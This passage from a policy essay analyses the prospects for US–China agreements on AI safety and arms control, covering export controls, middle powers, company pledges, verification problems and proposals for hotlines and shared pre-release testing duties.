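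American statements fit a race for lasting advantage better. The day after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent holds that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead, which implies that slowing down would increase the danger.

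Trump has left some room for rules, however. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He might therefore accept inexpensive tests or warnings, but a cap on training would threaten the value he wants to protect.

China talks more readily about international rules than the United States does, and its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But its latest five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government that is behind in AI can support global rules partly because they would restrain the country that is ahead. China hasn't publicly offered to limit its own most capable models, so it's unclear whether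 it would accept a binding cap.

The two governments would also disagree about where to set a cap. A limit near the current frontier would let China catch up with the United States. A freeze on each country's existing chips would preserve the American lead, much as a freeze on warheads would preserve the American and Russian advantage over China. Beijing would probably demand an end to chip export controls as one condition of a deal, but Washington is tightening the controls. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

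### Other states and the companies

The United States and China could run a hotline by themselves, but they couldn't track the world's chips without the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, has its own views on AI rules and export controls. In 2026 its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, jointly supported international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations. Berendsen also called export controls a Dutch decision and opposed an American bill to tighten limits on chipmaking equipment sold to China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Taiwan and South Korea would have similar bargaining power, and states that host large data centres would have to let inspectors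 in.

Middle powers, which have influence but do not lead in AI, can also write rules that the two largest powers decline to follow. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a meeting in Spain endorsed principles for the military use of AI, but the United States and China did not. These principles can guide the armed forces that adopt them, but they don't reassure a country that mainly fears an American or Chinese system. A middle power has more influence when it controls something the larger powers need, as the Netherlands does.

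Companies have no vote on a treaty, but governments depend on them to report incidents, run tests and keep records. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below a level that each company sets for itself. No outsider can penalise a company for breaking the promise.

Some people in the industry also hold views at odds with its commercial interests. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves and calling on researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such laws would make an international limit easier to carry out, but neither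 statement commits Meta to slowing down or Congress to passing them.

### Political will, rivalry and preparation

In Panda's view, politics obstructed nuclear verification more than technology did, and there is some evidence that the same is true of AI. Better sensors would not have changed the US vote against a UN panel that has no power to limit anything, or the decision by the United States and China not to publish a text of their understanding on military AI.

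Political will is harder to separate from technology when limits are binding. War on the Rocks argues that great powers hesitate partly because cheating would be hard to detect and nobody knows what military advantages AI will bring. A leader who can't tell whether a rival has stopped training has good reason to reject a cap, and outsiders may mistake that for a lack of will. Until negotiators can offer a limit with credible checks, nobody will know how much resistance would remain.

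Some analysts think the rivalry allows dialogue but little else. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

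Their forecast is persuasive for the next few months. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China has threatened to retaliate against the new chip rules. The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so it could end if they collapse. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings for a similar reason. But rivalry has not always prevented binding limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972 while Soviet weapons were helping North Vietnam fight American troops. The two countries had roughly equal forces and could verify compliance by satellite, and neither condition yet has a clear counterpart in AI.

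Advocates of anticipatory arms control want to prepare agreements before the politics are favourable. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit what they can do later. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, says experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war, and wants them to develop them "before paying a terrible price".

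The Cold War hotline supports the case for early preparation. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, publicly proposed one in 1960, and the superpowers adopted the idea within eight months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Preparation doesn't guarantee that a crisis will lead to agreement, and a crisis could just as easily make two rivals blame each other and race harder. But drafting definitions and rehearsing procedures is a small burden compared with the harm that a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could cause.

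Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such shared duties would go further than a hotline without capping anyone's capabilities. Each government would enforce them on its own companies without having to show the other any model weights. Officials could begin by agreeing which tests a developer must run, how soon it must report an incident to its own government, and what evidence that government would pass to the other.
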